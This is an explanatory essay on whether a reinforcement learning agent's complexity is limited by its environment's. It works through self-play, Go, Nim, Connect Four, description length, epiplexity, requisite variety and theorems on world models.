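# Is a reinforcement learning agent's complexity limited by its environment, and what does that mean for emergent behaviour?

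## The claim that an agent is only as complex as its environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program (the agent) acts in a setting (the environment) and receives a number (the reward) that measures how well it is doing. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play board games, simulated robots that walk and, more recently, language models that carry out long tasks with software tools.

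Agents trained in this way often do things that no reward term or instruction asked for, which researchers call emergent behaviour. If the training environment limited how complex this behaviour could become, designers could keep an agent simple by keeping its environment simple, and they would have some idea of the surprises to expect. In 2017 a group of researchers, most of them at OpenAI, wrote that an agent's complexity normally matches its environment's, but described an exception in the same abstract. Whether they were right depends on how one defines "agent", "environment" and, above all, "complexity".

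### A game for one player, and then for two

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes a small game in which a single agent places black stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The environment consists of the grid, the rule for placing stones and the scoring. At each step the agent observes the board and chooses an empty point. Its reward is the territory it holds at the end.

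An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. The policy is usually a neural network, which here would take the board as input and give a probability for each possible move. Training changes the numbers inside the network so that moves that led to more territory become more probable. The same scheme covers much larger systems. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training environments for language models, defines a policy as a function from the history of observations, actions and rewards to a probability distribution over the next action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones.

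The best solution to the one-player game is a line of 72 stones along the edge. An agent soon finds it and then has nothing more to learn. Leibo and colleagues write that "the cleverness obtainable by practicing this game is bounded".

If a second player places a white stone after each black one, White's stones and territory get in Black's way, and the game becomes Go. If White is also a learning agent, or an earlier copy of Black, this is called self-play. As either player improves, the other's task gets harder.

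Two different things now go by the name of environment. The bare environment is the board, the rules and the scoring, without the other player. The effective environment is what Black actually faces, and it includes White. Suppose the board is in state s and Black plays a. The probability that Black next sees the board s′ is

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ π_W(b | s, a),

where π_W is White's policy and the sum runs over those replies b that lead to s′. As long as White's policy stays fixed, Black has an ordinary one-player problem, with White as a sort of moving obstacle. When White learns, π_W changes and so does P, although nobody has touched a rule of the game.

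### The statement of 2017

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) wrote that the complexity of a trained agent is normally "closely related to the complexity of the environment", and that this suggests a highly capable agent requires a complex environment for training. They made an exception for competition with self-play, which can produce behaviour "far more complex than the environment itself". They demonstrated this with simulated bodies that learned to wrestle and to take penalty kicks, and cited Go as a familiar case. They attributed the added complexity to the competing agents, because the environment "effectively becomes more complex" as the opponents become more competent. An opponent of equal strength also poses a problem of about the right difficulty at every stage of learning.

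*Competitive Self Play*, OpenAI's announcement of the paper, states the normal case more strongly. People could design a separate task for each skill they wanted, but the resulting behaviour would be "bounded in complexity by the problems that the human designer can pose".

Bansal and colleagues assert the normal case to contrast it with the exception, but they don't argue for it. They neither define nor measure complexity, for agents or for environments. Their figures are mostly win rates, which show that one agent beats another but not that it is more complex.

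They contrast their work with an example of the normal case. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) trained simulated walkers on obstacle courses with hurdles, gaps, hovering platforms, walls and uneven ground. A program generated a new course for every attempt. The reward was mainly for forward speed and included no term for jumping or crouching, yet a two-legged walker learned to jump hurdles nearly as tall as its own body and to crouch under platforms. Each of these skills corresponds to an obstacle that the designers had put on the course, which is the pattern that the 2017 statement generalises. But the experiment shows only that richer terrain can bring out more skills. It did not test whether an agent could acquire something that the terrain did not call for, and Heess and colleagues did not measure the complexity of a course or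 a walker.

Li and colleagues still describe evaluating environment complexity as under-researched, and they leave the question of how environments relate to capabilities to future work.

### An upper limit and a requirement

The 2017 statement combines two claims that should be treated separately. The upper-limit claim is that an agent cannot become more complex than the environment that trained it, or C(agent) ≤ C(environment), where C is some measure of complexity. The requirement claim is that producing a highly capable agent takes a complex environment. This second claim is about the agent's capability, not its complexity.

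Bansal and colleagues say that an agent's complexity is normally closely related to that of its environment, and that this "suggests" a highly capable agent needs a complex environment for training. This inference assumes that highly capable agents are themselves complex, which is often plausible but not always true. In Nim, for example, an agent can play perfectly by following a simple rule.

In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from heaps. A player may take any number from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The perfect strategy is to write the heap sizes in binary, count the ones in each column, and make a move that leaves every count even. A player who can do this on every turn will win. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, for example, the units column has five ones and the eights column has one, both odd counts. Taking the whole heap of 9 makes every count even,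 which guarantees a win with perfect play. The environment and the perfect policy are both simple, and no player can do better than that policy. Nim is therefore compatible with the upper-limit claim but contradicts the requirement claim, at least if "highly capable" means unbeatable at the task.

For the opposite case, suppose a simulated walker learns to handle hurdles, gaps and platforms only when it trains on a course that contains all three. Suppose too that its network keeps so many quirks from its random starting values that a complete description of the network is longer than one of the course. The requirement claim then holds for this set of skills, because the walker needed the rich course, but the upper-limit claim fails, because the agent is more complex than the course.

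A simple environment can still be hard to learn, and neither claim implies otherwise. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained agents on Nim with the self-play method behind AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go. The agents managed small boards, but the method was limited to fewer than ten heaps. Zhou and Riis attribute this to the odd-or-even rule, which is hard for neural networks to learn from examples. If a few counters are hidden, the rest of a Nim position gives no clue to who is winning, whereas part of a Go board usually gives some. Training can therefore fail to find a short perfect policy even when one exists, so what an agent learns depends on the learning algorithm as well as the environment.

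The stronger reading of "closely related", that complex environments produce complex agents, is hard to defend. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) presents mathematical results on how a simple agent can operate effectively in an arbitrarily complex environment. An agent that needs to notice only a few features of its surroundings can ignore the rest. The environment could still set an upper limit on an agent's complexity, since a simple agent in a complex environment is well below that limit.

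The usual set-up of reinforcement learning also imposes no upper limit on the agent's complexity. According to *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), the environment in that set-up typically has a bounded capacity, while the designer can keep enlarging the agent. The paper's alternative places the agent inside the environment, which simulates it, so the environment necessarily has the greater capacity. In ordinary training, a limit would have to come from something else, such as what the reward gives the agent reason to learn.

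The claim that complex agents require complex environments has had more defenders lately. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) argues that steadily more complex environments, as well as better methods, have driven progress in reinforcement learning. The history fits this argument, but it would look much the same if researchers had simply moved on to harder environments whenever their agents mastered easier ones.

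In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020), Richard Ngo takes seriously the hypothesis that few environments, even complex collections of tasks, would lead a learning system to general intelligence in a straightforward way. He calls this the hard paths hypothesis. His main evidence is that chess, Go and StarCraft all needed less general intelligence than people had expected, and produced agents that were each good at only one game. One commenter replied that environments were not holding the field back, since nobody had failed to solve Go for lack of a good simulator. Ngo thought this was beside the point, because a different environment might still have taken the field much further.

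"Highly capable" is ambiguous in this exchange. A superhuman Go player is a fair objection to the requirement claim if the term means great skill at a single task, but not if it means competence at many tasks.

### Simon's ant

The idea that complexity comes from the environment is older than modern reinforcement learning. Its best-known version is from Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, in *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his 1969 book *The Sciences of the Artificial*. Simon considers an ant walking home across a beach. Its path is irregular and hard to describe because the ant turns aside for every pebble and takes every steep slope at an angle. Simon attributed that complexity to the surface of the beach. Another small creature with the same home might well follow a similar path, and so might a machine with a few rules such as "when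 faced with a steep slope, try climbing it obliquely".

Simon called this an empirical hypothesis. The test is whether a few simple properties of the ant are enough to explain its behaviour. He knew that an ant is intricate at the level of cells and molecules, but he thought this detail largely irrelevant to its path. He then proposed the same hypothesis for human thinking, with the reservation that he counted a person's memory as part of the environment to which the person adapts.

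The ant follows only a few rules, yet its path is complex, so complex behaviour does not require a complex policy. A complex policy can also produce simple behaviour. For example, a very large network trained on the one-player stone game would just lay stones along the edge. Observers who see only the behaviour can therefore overestimate or underestimate the complexity of the policy. The policy may also contain responses to situations that never arose while it was being observed.

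The 2017 abstract refers to the complexity of "the trained agent" in the normal case and of "behaviors" in the exception, so the two need not contradict each other. Two fairly simple wrestlers might produce an intricate fight because each is part of the other's environment. Showing that self-play makes the agents themselves more complex would require examining their policies as well as the fight.

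Simon's reservation about memory also matters here, because a trained network is largely a store of what the agent has learned. If all of that counts as environment, very little is left of the agent, and the upper limit holds almost by definition. The claim has content only if what training has put into the policy counts as part of the agent.

### Why Go is the hard case

The bare environment of Go can be described briefly. John Tromp and Bill Taylor's version of the rules, on Tromp's page *The game of Go*, takes ten numbered sentences, including the size of the board and the scoring. Yet the game has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, which Tromp and Farnebäck (2016) counted exactly in *Combinatorics of Go*.

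The depth of Go comes from the opponent rather than from that number, since White can answer each of Black's plans with the reply that spoils it. In the one-player game, each of the 361 points is either black or empty, which allows 2^361 arrangements, or about 5 × 10^108. That is also far too many for any computer to go through, yet the best strategy can be stated in one sentence.

AlphaGo Zero, a program from DeepMind, showed how much there is to learn in Go. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program began with random moves, received only the positions of the stones as input and learned entirely from games against itself. After three days it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none. It found standard sequences that human players had developed over centuries, and later in its training it dropped some of them for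 new variations.

The effective environment explains part of this. By the end of training, AlphaGo Zero was playing an opponent of superhuman strength, and it was no more skilled than that opponent. But the opponent was a copy of the agent, and its skill had come from the same ten rules and the same random start. Counting the opponent as part of the environment therefore doesn't explain where the complexity came from.

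The rules themselves are a possible source. Go involves no chance or hidden information, so its rules already determine which moves are best in every position. A short program could find those moves by following every line of play to its end, though no computer could ever finish running it. In that sense, a perfect player is hardly more complex than the game. AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games to learn to choose good moves within the time allowed. Whether those games added complexity or only brought out what the rules already contained depends on whether the measure of complexity includes the amount of computation required.

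## How complexity is measured, and when the upper limit holds

If a measure of complexity ignores computing time, one can prove a version of the upper-limit claim, and the proof covers self-play as well as ordinary training. This result has little bearing on real agents, though, because they must choose their actions within a limited time. Under measures that include computing time, a simple environment could produce a complex agent, but researchers have proved much less about these measures.

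### Description length

The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the object and then halts, however long it takes to run. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a short description, because a program can print "01" half a million times. A string of a million coin flips almost always needs a program about as long as the string. Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on the object (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, 2026).

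A trained policy is a long list of numbers, the weights w of its network. Four things determine these weights: the environment's code e, the learning algorithm a (including the network's layout and the number of training steps), the random seed s, and any starting data d, such as records of human games or a language model's pretraining text. The limit follows in four steps.

1. A training run is a computation. Repeating it with the same e, a, s and d gives the same weights, because a computer derives its "random" numbers from the seed by a fixed formula. Where differences in hardware timing alter the result, a record of those differences can count as part of s.
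2. Each of the four has a shortest program, of length K(e), K(a), K(s) or K(d).
3. Place these programs one after another, behind a short fixed program that runs them, carries out the training with their outputs and prints the final weights. Let c be the length of the fixed program. No separators are necessary, since this version of K admits only programs that mark their own end.
4. The combined program outputs w, so the shortest program for w cannot be longer:

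K(w) ≤ K(e) + K(a) + K(s) + K(d) + c.

This inequality is weaker than the upper-limit claim, C(agent) ≤ C(environment), because the environment is only one of the terms on the right. A designer could write a strong Go player into the learning algorithm, and the trained agent would then be more complex than the rules of Go without violating the inequality. The inequality also sets no minimum, so how complex an agent must be to succeed in an environment is a separate question. AlphaGo Zero started without human games, so d adds nothing in its case. The remaining terms are the rules, the learning program and the seed, all short compared with the network.

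The same limit holds for self-play. White's weights come out of the same computation as Black's, so the program that prints one set can print both. To print the players as they were at step t of training, the program also needs the number t, which takes a few dozen bits even for a run of a million steps. The effective environment, including the opponent, therefore stays within the limit throughout training. Self-play is not an exception when complexity is measured by description length, although Bansal and colleagues treated it as one. The moves of an outside opponent, such as a human player, are new data and count towards d.

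The seed can make K(w) large without making the agent more capable. A 64-bit seed adds little, but ten million starting weights drawn from physical noise, at 32 bits each, would give the network 320 million random bits, many of which might survive training. This is how the simulated walker in the earlier example could be more complex than its obstacle course. An untrained network has just as many random bits, so counting them doesn't measure what the agent has learned. In *Physical Complexity of Symbolic Sequences*, Adami and Cerf object to description length for this reason, since it is highest for random strings, which intuitively have no complexity.

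Some measures leave out the random part of an object but still allow unlimited computing time. *Sophistication*, for example, is roughly the length of the shortest description of an object's regularities. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) uses sophistication and two similar measures to argue that strong open-ended evolution is possible only in an undecidable system, roughly one where no algorithm can determine in advance which states it will reach. It conjectures that decidability similarly limits the stable growth of complexity under other measures that rate random objects as simple. The limit therefore probably still applies to self-play when the measure leaves out randomness.

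Description length also has a practical drawback. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that every formal system has some number L such that no proof within the system can show that a particular string's K is above L. According to Finzi and colleagues, L is often no more than a few thousand. Finding a short program for a network shows that its K is low, but nobody can prove that a particular network has a K of, say, a million bits.

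### Short rules and a long table

Connect Four shows what the limit leaves out. Two players take turns dropping discs into an upright grid of seven columns and six rows, and each disc falls to the lowest free cell in its column. The first player to line up four of their own discs horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins. If the board fills up without such a line, the game is a draw. These rules are a complete description of the bare environment.

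Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, worked out the result of perfect play from all 4,531,985,219,092 positions that can arise. His program first works forward from the empty board to find all the positions after each move. It then works backward from the full boards, marking a position as a win if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, a draw if no move wins but some move draws, and otherwise a loss. The calculation took 47 hours on a single processor core with 128 GB of memory, and the resulting table occupies 89.6 GB.

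Suppose the rules and a program for this procedure together take 20 kilobytes. The table is then about four and a half million times as long as the program that generates it, even though the table is already compact. A plain list with one of three results for each position would take about 900 GB. The table's description length is still at most 20 kilobytes, because the program outputs it and the 47 hours don't count towards the length.

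The 47 hours of computing would matter to a player. Böck also wrote a search program that finds the fastest win from a given position. On the empty board it needed 128 seconds without the table and 9.2 seconds with it. To get answers almost instantly, he stored the results for all 184,275 positions that can arise after eight discs, which took another five hours on 16 cores. A short program is therefore enough for a player that has two minutes, but one that must reply at once needs a long list of stored results. A trained network that picks its move without searching is like the second player.

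Fast, perfect play may require far less than 89.6 GB. The size of such a table depends on how it is encoded. Just to represent the set of all positions, Böck needed 95 million nodes of his data structure with one encoding and 60 million with another. A perfect player can also ignore positions that its own moves rule out. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) measures how large a Connect Four solution must be if it covers only what perfect play requires, and compares that with the full set of positions. Victor Allis solved the game in 1988 with what Böck calls a knowledge-based approach. There may well be a fast, perfect program that is much longer than the rules but much shorter than the table.

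### Adding a time limit

The obvious remedy is to add a time limit to the definition. The time-bounded description length Kᵗ(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x within t steps. *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (2026), a work on cryptography, relies on functions that take time T to compute. When t is far smaller than T, their outputs have a high Kᵗ, so producing them that quickly requires a longer program.

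The time limit also invalidates the third step of the proof above, because the combined program has to repeat the whole training run before it can print the weights. For AlphaGo Zero, that takes days of computation and millions of games, whereas a player has seconds or minutes to move. If t is the time available for a move, the combined program runs longer than t and is excluded, so the inequality no longer follows.

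Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, describes this trade-off in terms of work. The output of a short program has a short description, but it may be computationally deep, meaning that producing it from a description close to the shortest takes a lot of work. Doing less work may require a much longer description. Sunehag calls the stored results that make up the difference "work-reducing information", and gives chess endgame tables and the pretraining of language models as examples. On this view, AlphaGo Zero's millions of games produced a store of results that a player can use in the time it has, all of which the rules of Go already determined.

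### Epiplexity

Time-bounded description length still doesn't separate structure from noise. A pseudorandom generator is a short, fast program that stretches a short seed into a long string. No fast test can distinguish that string from coin flips, yet its Kᵗ is low because the generator and the seed are enough to reproduce it. To a learner without the seed, the string is noise with nothing in it to learn.

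Finzi and colleagues designed a measure called epiplexity to deal with both problems. AlphaZero is one of the puzzles that motivated them. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the learning algorithm is short, but the trained network has tens of millions of parameters and plays at a superhuman level. If computation can't increase information, it is hard to say what the network learned and where it came from. They answer that the computation did create information, in the sense that matters to an observer with limited computing time. To an observer with unlimited time, the best strategy in chess, as in Go, would contain little information, because exhaustive search would find it.

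The definition starts from a way of transmitting data in two parts. Let X be the data and P a program that assigns a probability to every possible X within a time limit T. The sender first transmits P, which takes |P| bits, and then the data in a code based on P. An outcome to which P gives probability 1/8 costs three bits, and in general the cost is log 1/P(X), with logarithms to base 2. Among all programs that keep to the time limit, one chooses the program P* that minimises the expected total,

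|P| + E[log 1/P(X)].

The epiplexity of the data is the length of this best program, |P*|. The second part, E[log 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy, the information that an observer with that much time cannot predict.

A longer program can reduce the total number of bits by leaving fewer to send. Suppose a file contains a million bits. A program of 100 bits that treats every bit as a coin flip leaves a million bits to send, for a total of 1,000,100. A program of 50,000 bits that captures some of the patterns might leave only 700,000, for a total of 750,000. If no other program gives a lower total within the time limit, the epiplexity is the length of this program, 50,000 bits. Now suppose that the file is the output of a long simulation, and that a program of 2,000 bits can reproduce it exactly but takes a thousand times as long. Raising the time limit enough to allow this program lowers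 the file's epiplexity to 2,000 bits, because an observer with more time can use a simpler model.

### Experiments with cellular automata

Finzi and colleagues tried the measure on very small worlds called elementary cellular automata. Each consists of a row of cells that are either 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict what a row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps.

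They compared three rules. Rule 15 produces a repeating pattern, which the networks soon predicted perfectly, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. With rule 30 the networks made no progress, giving maximal entropy and no epiplexity. With rule 54 they kept improving slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was high, while the entropy was between those of the other two rules.

All three rules have descriptions of the same length and take the same amount of computation to run, but the amount there was to learn ranged from almost nothing to a great deal. This counts against the idea that an agent's complexity normally follows its environment's, at least if the environment's complexity is measured by description length.

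A second experiment used rule 54 again, this time over 64 steps. Some networks predicted the last row directly, while others first wrote out every fourth row. With little computing power, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose as they received more of it. Finzi and colleagues think these networks were learning more of the moving patterns that the rule creates and what happens when those patterns collide. Beyond a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step networks did better and the epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because they had learned the short rule and applied it repeatedly. Without enough computing power to do this, the direct networks had needed a more complicated model. Finzi and colleagues expect such a fall to be rare with natural data, where the simple underlying program usually takes far too long to run.

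Networks can also learn a procedure that the program behind their data does not contain. In another experiment, a program generated sequences of 512 symbols using a random table, which gave the probability of each of eight symbols coming next, given the current one. The networks saw each sequence and part of its table. To predict well, they had to look up the probabilities they could see and estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far, whereas the program only looked them up. The networks learned both skills, and the estimated epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when all or none of it was.

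If an upper limit held for learners with limited time, the epiplexity of a program's output would exceed the program's length by at most a constant. Finzi and colleagues think no such limit exists, even for a learner with more time than the generating program, but they have not proved this.

### What epiplexity has not settled

The proven lower bound on epiplexity is modest. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, on which much of cryptography depends), some kinds of data have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of their length. For a trillion bits of data, the logarithm is about 40, so the theorem guarantees only some fixed multiple of 40 bits. The proof also doesn't identify the data. It shows that epiplexity can grow without limit, but it can't explain the megabytes in a game-playing network.

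The larger values are estimates from trained networks. The simpler method measures the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. This adds up how much worse the network predicted each batch of data during training than it would have at the end. A more rigorous method trains a second network on data from the first and counts the bits needed to transmit that training. The simpler method typically gives a figure several times higher, although the two mostly rank datasets in the same order. The figures are therefore better for comparing datasets than for measuring how far an agent exceeds its environment. Finzi and colleagues also warn that a network's size can greatly overstate the information in it, and this applies to AlphaZero's tens of millions of parameters.

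Epiplexity depends on how the data are presented as well as on what they contain. The same chess games had a higher epiplexity when the final board came before the moves than when it came after them, because working out the moves from the board is harder than the reverse. Networks trained in the harder order were later better at judging who was ahead than those trained in the easier order, and equally good at chess puzzles. In another comparison, small images contained more total information than chess games or web text but had the lowest epiplexity, because over 99% of that information was unpredictable detail. By the same reasoning, a training world with realistic graphics could have a long description and still give an agent little to learn.

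Epiplexity is also hard to apply to the upper-limit claim because it is a property of data, whereas the claim is about agents. One could measure the epiplexity of a record of an agent's games, or of its moves given the positions it faced. But that would capture the structure an observer could learn from the agent's behaviour against particular opponents, which may differ from the structure inside the policy. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) instead define an agent's epiplexity as the information that its internal state carries about the hidden structure of its environment. This is a different quantity, and they return to the data-based version when they have no access to the hidden structure. Other papers also use the data-based version. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), training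 data with higher epiplexity tended to give better results on unfamiliar tasks. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), the epiplexity of tasks that language models made for themselves fluctuated over nine rounds without rising steadily.

### Information about the environment

Biologists face a similar problem when they ask whether evolution makes organisms more complex. Adami and Cerf proposed to count only the part of a genome that carries information about the organism's environment, which they call its physical complexity. For a sequence s and an environment e they define it as

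K(s : e) = K₀(s) − K(s | e),

where K₀(s) is the full length of the sequence and K(s | e) is the part that remains random even to someone who knows the environment. A random sequence scores zero, which removes the problem with the seed.

Nobody can calculate these terms for a single genome, but one can estimate the difference from a population. Where a mutation does harm, selection keeps the genomes alike. Where it makes no difference, they vary freely. The estimate is therefore

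C = ℓ − Σ H(i),

where ℓ is the length of the genome and H(i) measures the variation at position i, from 0 if all genomes agree to 1 if every symbol is equally common. For a small RNA molecule in a soil bacterium, Adami and Cerf counted 73 positions and a total variation of 29, which gives a complexity of 44.

Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000), in *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, tracked this quantity in a population of 3,600 small computer programs that copied themselves with occasional errors. Each program had 100 instructions and gained extra processor time if it performed certain calculations on numbers from its environment. Complexity rose over the experiment. In one transition of about 200 generations, it went from about 49 to about 55 instructions. Adami and colleagues argue that complexity cannot fall in a large asexual population, as long as the environment is fixed and an organism's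 success depends only on its own genome.

They also write that "simple environments spawn only simple genomes", which is close to what Bansal and colleagues said about agents 17 years later. The claim about genomes appears in a list of circumstances in which complexity may fail to grow. The experiments did not test it, because they all used the same kind of environment.

Whether an upper limit holds here depends on which version of the measure one uses. Strictly speaking, information about an environment requires some uncertainty about which environment it is, and an agent cannot remove more uncertainty than there was:

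I(agent; environment) ≤ H(environment).

If a designer picks one of 1,024 equally likely mazes, the uncertainty is 10 bits, and no agent can hold more than 10 bits of information about which maze it is in, however long it trains. The rules of Go never vary, so the uncertainty about them is zero, and a Go player can hold zero bits of information about them by this measure. The limit always holds because the measure excludes everything an agent works out from fixed rules, which in Go is all of its skill.

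The estimate from populations has no such limit. If a genome stored the Connect Four table, and every wrong entry left its carrier with fewer offspring, no position in the genome could vary freely. The estimate would then equal the genome's full length of 89.6 GB, even though a few sentences describe the game.

Physical complexity also changes when an organism moves to a different environment. Adami and colleagues estimate that a bacterium that causes a lung disease has a complexity of nearly a million base pairs in the airways and close to zero almost everywhere else, because it can't survive there. They count the species that an organism evolves alongside as part of its environment, much as the effective environment includes the opponent, so co-evolution can raise a genome's complexity even if the climate and terrain stay the same. According to *How can we measure the information created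 by natural selection?* (2025), the measure can also reflect features of the environment that don't affect fitness, such as local patterns of mutation.

### How much a policy depends on what it observes

Researchers in reinforcement learning and cognitive science often use a narrower measure, which they call policy complexity. It is the mutual information between states and actions, or how much one learns about an agent's next action by seeing the state it is in. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

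I(A; S) = E[log π(a | s) − log p(a)],

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s and p(a) is how often the agent takes that action overall. An agent that behaves the same way everywhere scores zero. The score rises as the agent tailors its actions to its situation.

Wu and Sims trained agents to cross two small grid worlds, one with holes in the ice and the other with a cliff along one edge. They subtracted a penalty proportional to policy complexity from the reward and varied the size of the penalty. Agents with simpler policies collected less reward. When the researchers kept changing the layout, a heavier penalty reduced the drop in performance after each change but lowered the level the agents eventually reached.

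This measure has an upper limit too, since I(A; S) cannot exceed the variety of states the agent meets or the variety of its actions. It can be at most 2 bits with four possible moves, about 2.8 bits with the seven columns of Connect Four, and about 8.5 bits with the 361 points of a Go board. These limits are the same for a beginner and a champion. Policy complexity measures how much actions vary with the state, not how hard it is to work out the right action. A Connect Four player who used the columns in order, counting the discs on the board to keep track, would score close to 2.8 bits if no column filled up, while a perfect player who favoured the centre would score less.

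Another measure of complexity is how much of the past an agent has to remember. Kechrimparis, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex*, give the example of an agent that watches a series of coin flips and announces each time whether the result matches the one two flips earlier. This agent needs two bits of memory, whereas a perfect Connect Four player needs none because the board shows everything the player needs to choose a move. Kechrimparis and colleagues also found pairs of strategies in which the first needs more memory than the second on an ordinary computer but less on a quantum one, so the ranking of strategies by this measure can depend on the hardware.

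## What an environment requires of an agent that does well in it

According to the requirement claim, even an agent that performs optimally in a simple environment will not be highly capable, presumably because success there requires little. The claim therefore depends on how much an environment requires of the agents that succeed in it. Several results set a minimum, but whether that minimum grows with the environment's complexity depends mainly on what counts as success.

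### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The oldest of these results comes from W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In the 1950s he considered a regulator that tries to keep some quantity steady while disturbances push it around. He counted the variety of disturbances, responses and outcomes, meaning the number of distinguishable possibilities or the base-2 logarithm of that number. In logarithmic form, the law is

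V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where D stands for the disturbances, R for the regulator's responses and E for the outcomes. K is the variety that buffering removes before the regulator does anything, as the thick walls of a house even out changes in the weather.

Suppose a disturbance turns a dial to a number d from 0 to 7. The regulator sees d and adds a number r, with the dial returning to 0 after 7. The disturbances have a variety of 3 bits. A regulator that can add only 0 or 1 has a variety of 1 bit, so at least 2 bits remain in the outcomes. It does best by adding 1 whenever d is even, which confines the dial to 1, 3, 5 and 7. With four responses it could confine the dial to two positions, and it needs all eight to hold the dial at one. If the dial were so stiff that disturbances 0 and 1 had the same effect, as did 2 and 3 and so on, K would be 1 bit and four responses would be enough to hold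 the dial at one position.

People often quote the law without K, as a rule that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* rejects this version with a counterexample. A bacterium that looks for food and avoids poisons has only two actions, increasing or decreasing its rate of random movement, yet it copes with many kinds of danger and opportunity. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology". In the dial example, the law is indeed just counting, because different disturbances always lead to different outcomes if the response stays the same. Where many disturbances don't affect the outcome, a regulator can ignore them.

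The law also sets no minimum complexity for the regulator's rule. To hold the dial at 7, a regulator needs eight responses, but its rule is only r = 7 − d.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

In 1970, Conant and Ashby argued that a good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates, and concluded that a brain has to learn by forming models of its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the earlier theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible always responds to the same state in the same way. A regulator that does the same thing in every state would meet this condition without having a model of anything.

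Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, which the agent can observe fully, and that the agent has at least two actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action and doesn't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability of each next state s′, given each state s and action a.

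The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher at the next step, and the number of subgoals is its depth. A goal can also offer a choice between sequences. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

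From the policy of any such agent, one can work out an estimate P̂ of each true probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The error is at most 0.07 for an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0 and n = 101. If δ rises to 0.9, so that the agent may fail at nine-tenths of what is achievable, the limit rises to 0.22. Increasing the depth n to 10,001 then lowers it to 0.02. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can pursue very long goals. The guarantee is weak for rare events. With δ = 0 and n = 101, the limit for an event with a probability of 0.001 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so the agent may never have learned that the event can happen.

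The proof is a procedure for recovering the model from the agent's choices. For example, if a lock opens on 30% of attempts, one can use the procedure to find this number by watching the agent.

1. Give the agent a goal that involves trying the lock ten times, returning to it after each attempt. The agent may aim either for at most r openings or for more than r.
2. Note which of the two it pursues. These alternatives exclude each other, so a competent agent has to favour the more probable one.
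3. Repeat this with r = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At r = 2, "more than two" has a probability of 0.62, so the best agent pursues that. At r = 3, "at most three" has a probability of 0.65, and the agent switches.
4. Infer the probability from the switch. A switch at r = 3 is possible only if the lock opens on between about 26% and 35% of attempts. More attempts narrow the range.

An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. With δ = 0.4, for example, it could already switch at r = 2, because 0.38 is more than 60% of 0.62. It could not switch much earlier or later, because it would then be choosing an option far less likely to succeed than the other. The proof requires competence only at a small set of goals of this kind, not at every goal of depth n.

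The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only immediate goals. Suppose a lamp comes on 90% of the time when an agent presses the left button and 20% of the time when it presses the right one. An agent that has to light the lamp at the next step presses the left button, and would do the same if the figures were 30% and 20%, because it needs to know which action is best but not how good it is. Richens and colleagues prove that even when an agent with only one-step goals is perfect, its policy sets no useful limit on any of these probabilities.

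In an experiment, they trained agents in random worlds with 20 states and five actions, using records of random behaviour that varied in length. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none strictly met the theorem's condition. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agents' average shortfall was no more than 4%. This suggests the result doesn't depend on the condition holding exactly, at least in very small worlds.

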